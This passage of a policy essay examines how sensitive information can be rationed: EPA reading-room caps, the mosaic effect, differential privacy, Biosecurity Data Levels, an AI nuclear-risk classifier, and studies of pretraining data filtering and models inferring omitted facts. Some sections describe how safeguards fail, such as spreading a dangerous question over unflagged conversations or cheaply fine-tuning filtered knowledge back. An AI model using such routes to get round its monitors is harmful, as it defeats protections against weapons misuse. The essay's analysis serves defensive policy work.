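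The financial executives were surprised by how much their systems depended on each other, and planned a joint exercise with the telecommunications industry to simulate an attack. They might never have learned of this dependence if Gorman had burned his dissertation. But the alarm of people who saw the map is only weak evidence of what an attacker could have done with it, and outsiders could not judge the risk because the *Post* agreed not to print the results.

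### Ten facilities a month

An office that cannot remove the sensitive part of its records can limit how many records each person sees. The US government has done this with chemical accident scenarios since 2000.

Under the Clean Air Act, facilities that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals must analyse hypothetical accidents, including how far a toxic cloud could travel. They send these analyses to the Environmental Protection Agency, which planned to put them online. The FBI objected that people anywhere in the world could then search anonymously for a facility to attack. In 1999 Congress exempted the analyses from the Freedom of Information Act for at least a year and told the President to assess the risk of terrorism and the safety benefits of disclosure.

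The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) explains how the two agencies weighed the benefits of releasing accident scenarios against the risks. They could not calculate either because the scenarios had never been public. As evidence of the benefits, they used an older public register of toxic emissions. Facilities that the press had named as the worst polluters seemed to have cut their emissions significantly more than the others. Critics attributed the cuts to economics, technology and other regulations, and the agencies accepted that several causes had contributed.

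The resulting rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000). They treat requests differently depending on how much of the collection someone wants and how close they live to the facilities it covers.

| What a person wants | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| Scenarios for facilities anywhere in the country | Paper copies for up to 10 facilities a month in a federal reading room, with photo identification and a signed statement |
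| Scenarios for facilities that could affect the district where they live or work | Paper copies without a cap, with proof of home or workplace |
| Whether one address may be in a danger zone | An answer online, by telephone or by post |
| Technical assumptions, such as wind speed | Online access |
| A state or national ranking of facilities by their scenarios | Nothing, and an official who releases one may face prosecution |

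Visitors to the reading rooms may take notes but not photocopies. More than 15,000 facilities had to file plans in 2000, so one person reading ten a month would have needed 125 years to read them all, while 125 people pooling their notes could have finished in a year. The reading rooms keep sign-in sheets, but federal rooms index them by name only as privacy law allows, so little besides the signed statement stops someone from visiting two rooms in the same month.

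The cap makes it hard to compare facilities and find the one that could do the most harm. It does not protect any particular facility, because an attacker who has already chosen one can read its scenario on the first visit. Local officials may tell the public the figures from a scenario, provided they do not use the format of the original plan or of EPA's database. The same figure may therefore be lawful to release in a letter but not in a database extract. This distinction fits the cap's purpose, since nobody can easily sort 15,000 letters by the size of the danger zone.

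Some legitimate work, such as studying whether facilities have become safer, also needs the whole collection. The rules let EPA give the scenarios to qualified researchers, who may not pass them on.

The cap was still in force in August 2026. Many of the reading rooms now require an appointment several days in advance so that staff can print the pages, according to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*.

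The present dispute is about what else the public should see. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposed undoing much of a 2024 rule on chemical safety. According to an EPA summary, the proposal would remove most of the 2024 provisions on public information and offer limited information through an online tool. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* criticizes EPA for having already removed a public data tool without notice.

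The environmental law group Earthjustice objects that more than 177 million Americans live where a worst-case chemical release could reach them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, argues that too much transparency helps terrorists choose targets. The reading-room rules gave something to both sides by letting residents read everything about nearby plants while limiting strangers to ten plants a month. That compromise is harder to reproduce online, where it is difficult to verify who lives nearby.

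### The "mosaic effect" in open-data policy

Federal agencies that publish data must also consider what others have published. A dataset that poses no risk by itself may identify a person or threaten security when combined with other available information. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the President, called this the *mosaic effect* in its 2013 open-data policy.

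In the best-known example, from the 1990s, Massachusetts gave researchers the hospital records of state employees with names removed but birth dates, sexes and postcodes included. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Six voters shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in Weld's postcode, so Sweeney could pick out his hospital record.

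A law signed in January 2019 made federal data open by default and required official guidance to account for the privacy and security risks of combining data. The Office of Management and Budget issued that guidance in January 2025 as memorandum M-25-05, under which agencies weigh the mosaic effect when deciding what to release.

Under both this open-data guidance and the 2005 guidelines, an office should check other public sources. Finding the same information elsewhere is a reason to publish under the 2005 guidelines, but finding related information may be a reason to withhold under the open-data guidance. The water department therefore has to check whether another source already names the valve that supplies the hospital or only provides information that would identify it when combined with the department's records, although it cannot check data that others will publish later.

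### Two totals and one salary

Combinations of numbers are easier to analyse. Suppose a department has 11 employees and answers questions about their total pay, but refuses any question about fewer than five people. Someone asks two questions:

- What do all 11 employees earn together? The answer is $825,000.
- What do the ten who have worked here for more than a year earn together? The answer is $730,000.

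Both questions satisfy the rule, but the difference between the answers is the newest employee's salary, $95,000.

The department could add a second rule and refuse any question whose group differs from an earlier group by fewer than five people. That would block this pair of questions but still allow three others. Suppose the newest employee works upstairs and belongs to the union. Of the other ten, five work upstairs but are not in the union, and five are in the union but work downstairs.

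| Group | Who is in it | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Upstairs staff | The newest employee and the first five | $435,000 |
| Union members | The newest employee and the second five | $485,000 |
| Staff of more than a year | The first five and the second five | $730,000 |

Any two of these groups differ by at least six people, but the first two totals together count the newest employee twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the third total, which covers everyone else, leaves $190,000, twice the newest employee's $95,000. The department could keep adding rules, but it would have to check every new question against every combination of earlier ones, and refusing to answer can also reveal information.

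### Differential privacy and its budget

*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, avoids this by adding random noise to the answers. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what a reader sees. Take two versions of a dataset that differ only in whether they include one person. For every possible set of answers S, a method with privacy loss ε must satisfy

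Pr(answer is in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer is in S, without the person)

and the same with the two versions swapped. A small ε means strong protection. If ε is 1, including the person can make any result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that someone was in the data could become at most 73% sure.

The usual method for a total draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The average size of the noise is the most that one person can add to the total, divided by ε. If the department caps salaries at $200,000 for this purpose and sets ε at 1, each total will be wrong by $200,000 on average. The difference between two such totals will be wrong by $300,000 on average, because the two errors partly cancel, and that still hides a salary of $95,000 very well. But this much noise makes the payroll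 figure of $825,000 nearly useless. In an agency with 11,000 employees and a payroll of $825 million, the same noise would change the total by only about 0.02%.

Each further answer reveals a little more, and the *composition rule* limits how much. If the department adds fresh noise to each answer, the probability of getting two particular answers is the product of their separate probabilities. The limits multiply as well, and

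e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

so the privacy losses add up. Two answers with an ε of 1 each have a total loss of at most 2, and the reader who began at 50% could now become 88% sure. The rule holds even if the reader chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. For a long series of questions, statisticians can prove tighter limits if they accept a small chance that the guarantee fails.

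An office can therefore limit the total ε across all its answers. If the large agency sets the limit at 1 and expects ten questions, it can use 0.1 for each. The noise becomes ten times larger, about $2 million on average, but that is still 0.24% of the payroll. After the tenth question, the agency must stop answering or accept a larger privacy loss.

This resembles the cap of ten facilities a month, but it has two advantages. The agency can apply the budget to the whole dataset instead of to each reader, so readers can't get around it by pooling their answers. The limit on what the answers add also holds whatever other information a reader has, including information published later.

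### The Chinese Wall model

David Brewer and Michael Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) instead leaves the records exact and makes access depend on what the reader has already seen. In finance, a Chinese wall is a barrier that keeps confidential information in one part of a firm from reaching another. Brewer and Nash turned this practice into rules that a computer could enforce.

The computer keeps each client company's information in a separate dataset and groups competitors into *conflict classes*. Suppose a consulting firm advises two banks and three oil companies. A new consultant may open any file. Once she has read a file on Oil Company A, she may read more about that company and about one bank of her choice, but she can't open the files on Oil Companies B and C. A colleague who started with B can't open the files on A and C, even though the two consultants have the same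 job and are equally trustworthy. The firm therefore needs at least three consultants to serve all three oil companies.

The model's second rule lets people write in a company's file only if they cannot read identifiable information about any other company. Without this rule, the consultant could copy something about Oil Company A into Bank 1's file, where a colleague who advises Bank 1 and Oil Company B could read it. Neither would have opened a forbidden file, but the secret would have reached a competitor's adviser. Taken literally, the rule prevents a consultant with two clients from writing in either file. Information can move freely once someone has disguised it so that nobody can tell which company it concerns.

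The same idea could solve Quist's problem of the employee who borrowed two Confidential reports that together counted as Secret. If the library had put both reports in one conflict class, its computer would have blocked the second loan. But someone would first have had to notice that the reports were dangerous together, and the system could not stop two employees from borrowing one each and sharing what they read.

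### Why numbers are easier to ration than ideas

All these measures depend on counting units, such as facilities, people's records or companies' files. Ideas do not come in such units. A weapons designer may find nothing useful in a long textbook but learn the point they had missed from one sentence in a magazine.

A cap also works best when the records are independent. Each accident scenario depends on a particular plant's tanks and neighbours, so someone who has read ten still knows little about the eleventh. A cap would protect a physics textbook less well, because a reader of ten chapters may be able to work out much of the eleventh.

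Adding noise is even less suitable. A payroll total that is off by 0.02% is still useful, but there is no obvious way to add a comparably small error to an explanation of a chain reaction. A small error might have no effect, or a skilled reader might notice and correct it, while a large error would mislead students as well as weapons designers.

Differential privacy also protects the wrong thing. It hides each record so that an office can safely publish the general pattern, but in a mosaic that pattern is often the secret. Suppose 40 of the shipyard's delivery notes record a replacement of the same submarine pump. With an ε of 1 for each note, the published count would be off by about one on average. Readers could not tell whether any particular note existed, but they would still learn that the pump keeps failing. Giving all 40 notes together the same protection as a single note would require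 40 times as much noise, which would also obscure every other count of about that size.

The Chinese Wall model works without added noise, but it requires a complete record of what each reader has seen. A consulting firm can keep such a record for its clients' files, but not for general knowledge, which its consultants also get from books, colleagues and their own reasoning.

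## How a developer could sort an AI system's knowledge by level

The developer of an AI system chooses most of its training data, whereas a consulting firm cannot stop its staff from reading newspapers. The developer can leave documents out, a practice called *data filtering*, or keep them in and block some of the system's answers later. Either way, the developer first has to decide which knowledge to restrict and how strictly.

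A developer could sort an AI system's knowledge by level in four steps. Suppose a bank is building an assistant for its branch staff and worries that a robber will get access to it.

1. *Name the capability to prevent.* "Helping someone get into the vault of one of our branches" is specific enough to test. "Misuse" is not.
2. *Sort knowledge by how much it contributes to that capability.* An explanation of how locks work contributes little, because a robber can find one in a library. The hours when a particular vault stands open contribute a lot.
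3. *Attach a control to each level.* The assistant could discuss locks with any employee, but give a vault's hours only to the manager of that branch.
4. *Provide for review and release.* Once a branch changes its hours, the old ones are nearly harmless. An employee who gets a refusal also needs someone to appeal to.

If the bank sorted by subject instead, it would probably block everything about vaults, including how to free a colleague stuck inside one.

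### The Biosecurity Data Levels

The fullest proposal of this kind, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), aims to keep AI systems from helping people design viruses that could cause a pandemic. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, the main concern is research models that learn from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, rather than ordinary chatbots.

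The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who may use the data | Some of the added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | People with managed accounts | Access logs and download limits |
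| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | People with accredited identities | Hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe illness, or resist immunity and treatment | People with approval for a particular use | A secure computing environment |
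| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | People who have passed screening beforehand | Facial recognition and a record of where the data came from |

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, guesses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that about 99% of biological data would be at BDL-0 and that the top levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. Nobody has counted, and Pannu says private laboratories' output is especially hard to see.

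At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*, where they send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a British system, already gives researchers this kind of access to patient records. If someone trains a model on the most hazardous data, the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, also have to stay inside the environment. Otherwise a developer could lawfully obtain restricted data and then publish a model trained on it.

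The levels are a kind of compilation rule for data that AI models learn from. One measurement of how a mutation affects a virus may tell a biologist very little, but 100,000 of them might let a model predict the effects of unmeasured mutations. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest that the detailed rules should account for how much data an experiment collects. This raises the same problem as the 500 missile silos, because a laboratory could stay below any fixed limit by publishing in instalments unless the rules counted related datasets together.

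Sorting by pathogen would be simpler than sorting by capability, because an official could check a virus's name against a list without predicting what a model will learn. However, the list would also restrict harmless data about a dangerous virus, such as the number of patients in each town. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) discusses the difficulty of sorting by capability.

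The BDL proposal depends on such predictions. It assumes that a model needs data closely related to the capability, particularly *functional* data, which link a virus's genes to what the virus does. It acknowledges that some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If those models became good enough, the levels would need revising, because many such sequences would be only at BDL-1. The proposal calls for tests comparing models trained with and without particular datasets. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering works selectively but that its effects may not survive further training.

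### Why only new data, and who would sort it

The controls would apply only to new data, because data already on the open web cannot be recalled. Quist made much the same point about classifying public facts. Anyone who wanted to retrain a model could still use the old data, but functional data are expensive to produce and require a laboratory and trained staff, so Pannu sees them as a useful point of control.

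Developers who want to leave out dangerous data now have to guess which data are dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. The scientist in charge of a project would choose a level before collecting any data. A local or regional committee would check that choice by a fixed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

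This is more generous than the classification system, in which the shipyard's engineer cannot appeal to an independent judge before the spreadsheet becomes secret. The proposal draws this lesson from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research. NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists find their decisions hard to appeal. Many NIH safety rules also bind only institutions that take its money, while the new rules would cover private laboratories too. If Congress is slow, the proposal would let the NIH start with rules of its own.

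Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", because people interpret that differently, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all use the same words. They expect the Board to replace the phrase with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it did, two laboratories could reasonably put the same dataset at different levels.

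Other proposals would restrict the models as well as the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a scheme from NTI, a security organisation, that sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. Users of the safest tools would need no checks, while users of the riskiest would have to document their project and show that their institution supervises it. The post, by an academic, points out that universities reward researchers for releasing their work openly but give them little credit for managing access. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends a federal office for biological data, access controls based on sensitivity, and more openness from AI developers about the biological data they train on.

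### Would the levels have slowed the COVID-19 response?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, raises the pandemic as a difficult case. The virus's genome appeared online on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

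The workshop paper already addresses this objection by proposing to remove the restrictions for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a companion article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), proposes expert panels that could lift restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak.

The blog post replies that the exemption would be hardest to use when researchers needed it most. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and a panel might not have met. This is a good objection to the procedure, but not to the levels themselves. Governments could lift the restrictions automatically when doctors identify a new virus in patients, and require a panel to meet only if someone wants to restore them. The disadvantage is that data published in the first week would stay public even if the outbreak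 ended in the second.

The exemption also has to cover viruses related to the new one. Pannu explains that vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because scientists had spent years studying the first SARS virus, which was no longer spreading. If the exemption covered only the pathogen causing the outbreak, similar research on related viruses might stay restricted. The *Science* article's wording, "relevant data", is therefore better than the workshop paper's.

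Pannu also notes that designing the vaccine took far less time than testing, approving and distributing it. A few days' delay at the start would have been a small part of the total time, but it could still have pushed back every later step.

### Could a model be "born secret"?

American law may already restrict what an AI model can output about nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that Restricted Data could include the output of an AI system. If a model generates instructions for building a nuclear bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the instructions from public sources. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's answers.

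In Zhang and Henderson's view, what counts as secret may depend on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers could be secret. If the company publishes the weights, anybody can download them, and filtering becomes extremely difficult. The weights, or the part of them that stores the nuclear information, might then be secret as soon as training stores that information.

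It would be hard to separate the restricted part of a model's knowledge from the rest. An official can black out a paragraph of a magazine article, but what a model learned from that paragraph may be spread across a huge number of weights that also store harmless knowledge. The government might therefore have to restrict the whole model or none of it.

Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would hold a developer liable even for an answer drawn from public sources. The wording of the Atomic Energy Act supports this view more strongly than the *Progressive* case does, because Judge Warren believed that one of the article's three concepts was still secret.

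A prosecution would also depend on what the developer intended or had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson note that once Warren found the article dangerous, he more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to expect harm. A developer that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models would find it especially hard to deny having such reason. Developers might respond by publishing fewer warnings, which would leave everyone else less informed.

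To reduce this uncertainty, Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process for evaluating models. Large companies can talk to officials privately, but smaller ones may not know whom to call. Zhang and Henderson also think federal law might override state rules on nuclear information, such as those in SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024.

Even so, they doubt that restricting information is the right tool. Governments can guard plutonium instead, but the only equivalent in biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA, is weaker. Pannu estimates that 80% of the companies that make synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, but a criminal can go to one of the others. The case for restricting data is therefore stronger for viruses than for bombs, at least until screening becomes mandatory.

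### The nuclear classifier

A developer that wants to keep nuclear secrets out of its model's answers may not know what the secrets are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it.

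Anthropic turned the list into a *classifier*, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email, and announced it in August 2025. Because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not hand over users' conversations, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

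All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed equal 3.8% of all prompts. Harmful prompts therefore made up about 73% of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). A test of 300 prompts would have about 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier would have missed 11, and 81 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 81.

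In ordinary use, most conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 such conversations are harmful, and the classifier catches about 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 999 harmless conversations, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. It flagged users who were only discussing news from the Middle East, but another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running.

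Reading conversations together helped to clear innocent users, but the mosaic problem remains because the summaries cover only conversations that the classifier has already flagged. If someone spread a dangerous question over 20 conversations, each too harmless to flag, none of them would be summarized. To catch them, the company would have to compare unflagged conversations too, which would mean far more surveillance of ordinary users.

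A more basic objection comes from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, who has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she calls Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

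Khlaaf is right that a model cannot copy a document it has never read, but the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible bomb design without reading the secret documents. The classifier can also reveal that a user is trying to develop a weapon, even if the model's answers are useless. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the test results, which show that the classifier detects worrying conversations but not that Claude could have given dangerous answers without the classifier.

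The arrangement also depends on good relations with the government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). A week later, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. A developer that lost contact with the NNSA could keep using its old list of warning signs but would have trouble knowing when to change it.

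### Ten kinds of knowledge about electricity markets

Electricity markets are an example of how the same steps might work in a field where most of the knowledge is harmless. The sorting below is invented and has no official standing.

Suppose a developer wants its model to help traders, students and regulators, but not to help anyone plan an attack that causes a blackout. It uses three levels:

- *Level 0* stays in the training data, and the model may discuss it with anyone.
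- *Level 1* stays out of the training data, but users whose identity the developer has checked may look it up.
- *Level 2* stays out of the developer's models altogether. The company that runs the facility may use it with AI only on its own secure system.

The table compares these levels with three legal tests. Under the securities test, "restricted" means someone with the information might not be allowed to trade a power company's shares. Other rules cover trading in electricity itself. The compilation test assumes a federal agency controls the information. The infrastructure definition is the energy regulator's rule on specific engineering, vulnerability and design details.

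| Kind of knowledge | Securities test | Compilation test | Infrastructure definition | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing theory | Free | Free | Free | 0 |
| Market law and auction rules | Free | Free | Free | 0 |
| Power engineering as universities teach it | Free | Free | Free | 0 |
| A price forecast based on public data | Free | Free | Free | 0 |
| Published past prices for each place | Free | Depends on what the whole reveals | Free | 0 |
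| General locations of power stations and lines | Free | Depends on what the whole reveals | Free | 0 |
| A power company's confidential fuel costs | Restricted if material | Free | Free | 0 |
| An unannounced shutdown at a named power station | Restricted if material | Free | Unclear | 1 |
| A ranking of a region's weak points, based on public data | Free | Restricted if damaging | Restricted if an agency holds it and FOIA exempts it | 2 |
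| Operating particulars of a named facility | Usually free | Free, unless several together reveal more | Restricted if they would help an attacker and FOIA exempts them | 2 |

The tests give the same result for theory, law, general engineering and the price forecast. The forecast might be worth millions to a trader but would not help anyone cause a blackout.

The two doctrines differ most on the ranking of weak points. An analyst who worked it out from public data could trade on it, but an official could classify the same ranking if the government controlled it. A developer that borrows the infrastructure definition should drop its conditions about agencies and FOIA. Those conditions determine which records the government may withhold, but an attacker can use a ranking that no agency has seen.

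A single document containing one facility's operating details may be dangerous by itself, which is almost the reverse of a mosaic. The securities test usually doesn't restrict such details, because a reasonable investor would rarely care about them. The compilation test is also of little use for a single document.

Fuel costs are at level 0 only because they do not help someone cause a blackout. A developer would still need permission to use them. A developer who wanted to prevent insider trading instead would move the fuel costs and the unannounced shutdown to the top level, and could move the ranking and most operating details to the bottom. A developer worried about both would sort everything twice and give each item the stricter of its two levels.

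The levels also need different review dates. The shutdown can move to level 0 as soon as the company announces it, while the operating details may stay sensitive until the facility closes or changes its equipment. The developer could review the ranking whenever the region builds a major line, though a new line might only move the weak point elsewhere.

Past electricity prices are the hardest to assign to a level. In many markets, a price gap between two towns suggests that the transmission line between them is full, so a long record of prices can show which lines are often under strain. Traders and regulators need those records every day, and anybody can download them, so level 0 seems right. But a model that has read the price records, the maps and the engineering textbooks may be able to roughly rank the weak points itself. Even if the developer keeps every finished ranking out of the training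 data, it may still have to check the model's answers for new ones.

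## Whether an AI system can work out what was left out

Sorting an AI system's knowledge by level works only if the model cannot rebuild the restricted detail from the general principles it keeps. The Nth Country Experiment tested whether a few young physicists could work out restricted details in this way. Researchers have since tested AI models, first with harmless puzzles and then by removing whole subjects from the training data.

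### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can learn a fact that none of its training documents states. They gave five famous cities meaningless names, so that Paris became "City 50337". They then *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a small set of new examples. Each example gave the distance or direction between a renamed city and a known one. One gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

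That distance leaves a circle of possible places. A second distance, from another known city, normally cuts these to two, and a third leaves one. Together, the examples form a mosaic that identifies Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added errors to the distances, to stop the model from relying on a close neighbour or on memorised distances.

After fine-tuning the model on about 5,000 examples per city, the researchers asked it which city City 50337 was. The prompt included none of the examples, and the model could not write out any reasoning. Ten fine-tuned copies gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The copies could also use what they had inferred. When asked what people eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong choices, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

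The model seems to have drawn the conclusion during training. When the researchers instead showed the original model up to 200 examples and asked the same questions, it essentially failed. A developer who checks a model's written reasoning would therefore not see this kind of inference.

The ability was unreliable. In another task, the models learned simple arithmetic rules such as "add 14" from examples but struggled with more complicated ones. When two rules alternated at random, the models identified them better than chance but still poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested on both. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning. The study's examples were also unusually helpful because thousands of them repeated the label "City 50337", whereas hints about a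 real secret may be in unrelated documents that never name it.

### Right and wrong inferences

Later experiments found the same ability in other forms. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can use facts from earlier training to explain what they observe later. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which models trained only to choose the riskier of two options then described themselves as risky. Betley, Cocola and colleagues found in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* that a model fine-tuned on 90 individually harmless facts took on the identity of the person those facts together described.

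Such inferences can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models in *Generalization or Hallucination* and concluded that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. A model links things that appear together in its training, whether or not one causes the other. If it has read about several dentists in Lyon who speak French and own boats, and then learns of another dentist in Lyon, it may conclude that she speaks French, which is probably right, and that she owns a boat, which is a guess. Anyone who uses a model to fill in a missing detail has to work out which kind of inference it made.

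### Removing hazardous biology from a language model

The city experiment added hints to a finished model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from the beginning on data filtered to remove knowledge of biological threats. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to such threats. With their stricter filter, they discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. They replaced these documents with harmless text, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount.

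The researchers measured what the models had lost with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on it, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder test, models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no net loss of ability outside biology.

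The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that such a run would cost only about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expected good data to be harder to get than computing time, since making the WMDP questions and datasets had cost more than $200,000.

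The filtered models could use the missing information as soon as it was supplied with the question. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions from summaries of scientific papers, asking for questions that a non-expert would find easy with the summary but hard without it. When the filtered models could read the summary, they performed well, as the unfiltered model did, so the filter had removed facts without removing the ability to understand them. A further safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, made the models much worse at using the summaries, though it did not hold up in every test.

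O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to limit broad areas of knowledge better than narrower behaviours. If that is right, filtering should do little against the general skills, such as algebra, that a model needs to derive a missing fact.

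The experiment is also a weaker test of a level scheme than it seems. The filter chose documents by their vocabulary, so it probably removed much of the theory around the hazardous facts along with the facts. The models could not rebuild the facts, but they had also lost some of the material needed to do so.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

Anthropic tried to remove less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small AI model to score each training document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

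The unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP questions, and the filtered model scored 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed one third of the unfiltered model's margin over chance (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Scores for general knowledge, prose and computer code did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were too noisy to be clear. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what filtering had removed.

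The remaining 5.8 points are hard to interpret because the filter may have missed some documents, the model may have inferred some answers from permitted text, or the questions may have been easy to guess. The unfiltered model's score was itself low, well below the 46% that can be reached on the biology questions by picking the longest answer. Because that model had little knowledge to lose, the result is weaker evidence of how much a more capable model would lose.

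The study also shows how hard it is to choose which documents to remove. The researchers had no labelled examples of harmful text, so they compared their classifiers on documents written by AI models. The classifier that did best on these made the filter worse when the researchers added it as a second check. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, possibly because real documents differ from artificial ones.

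### Biological models without viruses

Developers of specialised biological models have removed data by type of organism, which is easier to identify than harmful text. The developers of ESM3, which is trained on proteins, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its public version. As a result, that version was much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly any worse for other proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which is trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells), and the model did poorly on predictions about human viruses.

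Some of the researchers behind the Biosecurity Data Levels later fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses that its developers had excluded from its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses that were not in the new data, and that it improved on a test about how the COVID-19 virus escapes immunity. But the researchers had no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned or whether the exclusion had harmed the model in other ways.

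Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training matched pairs. They used the design of ESM-2, an older protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one model on all the proteins and another without the viral ones. They had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table shows how much the correlation improved between the smallest size and the largest.

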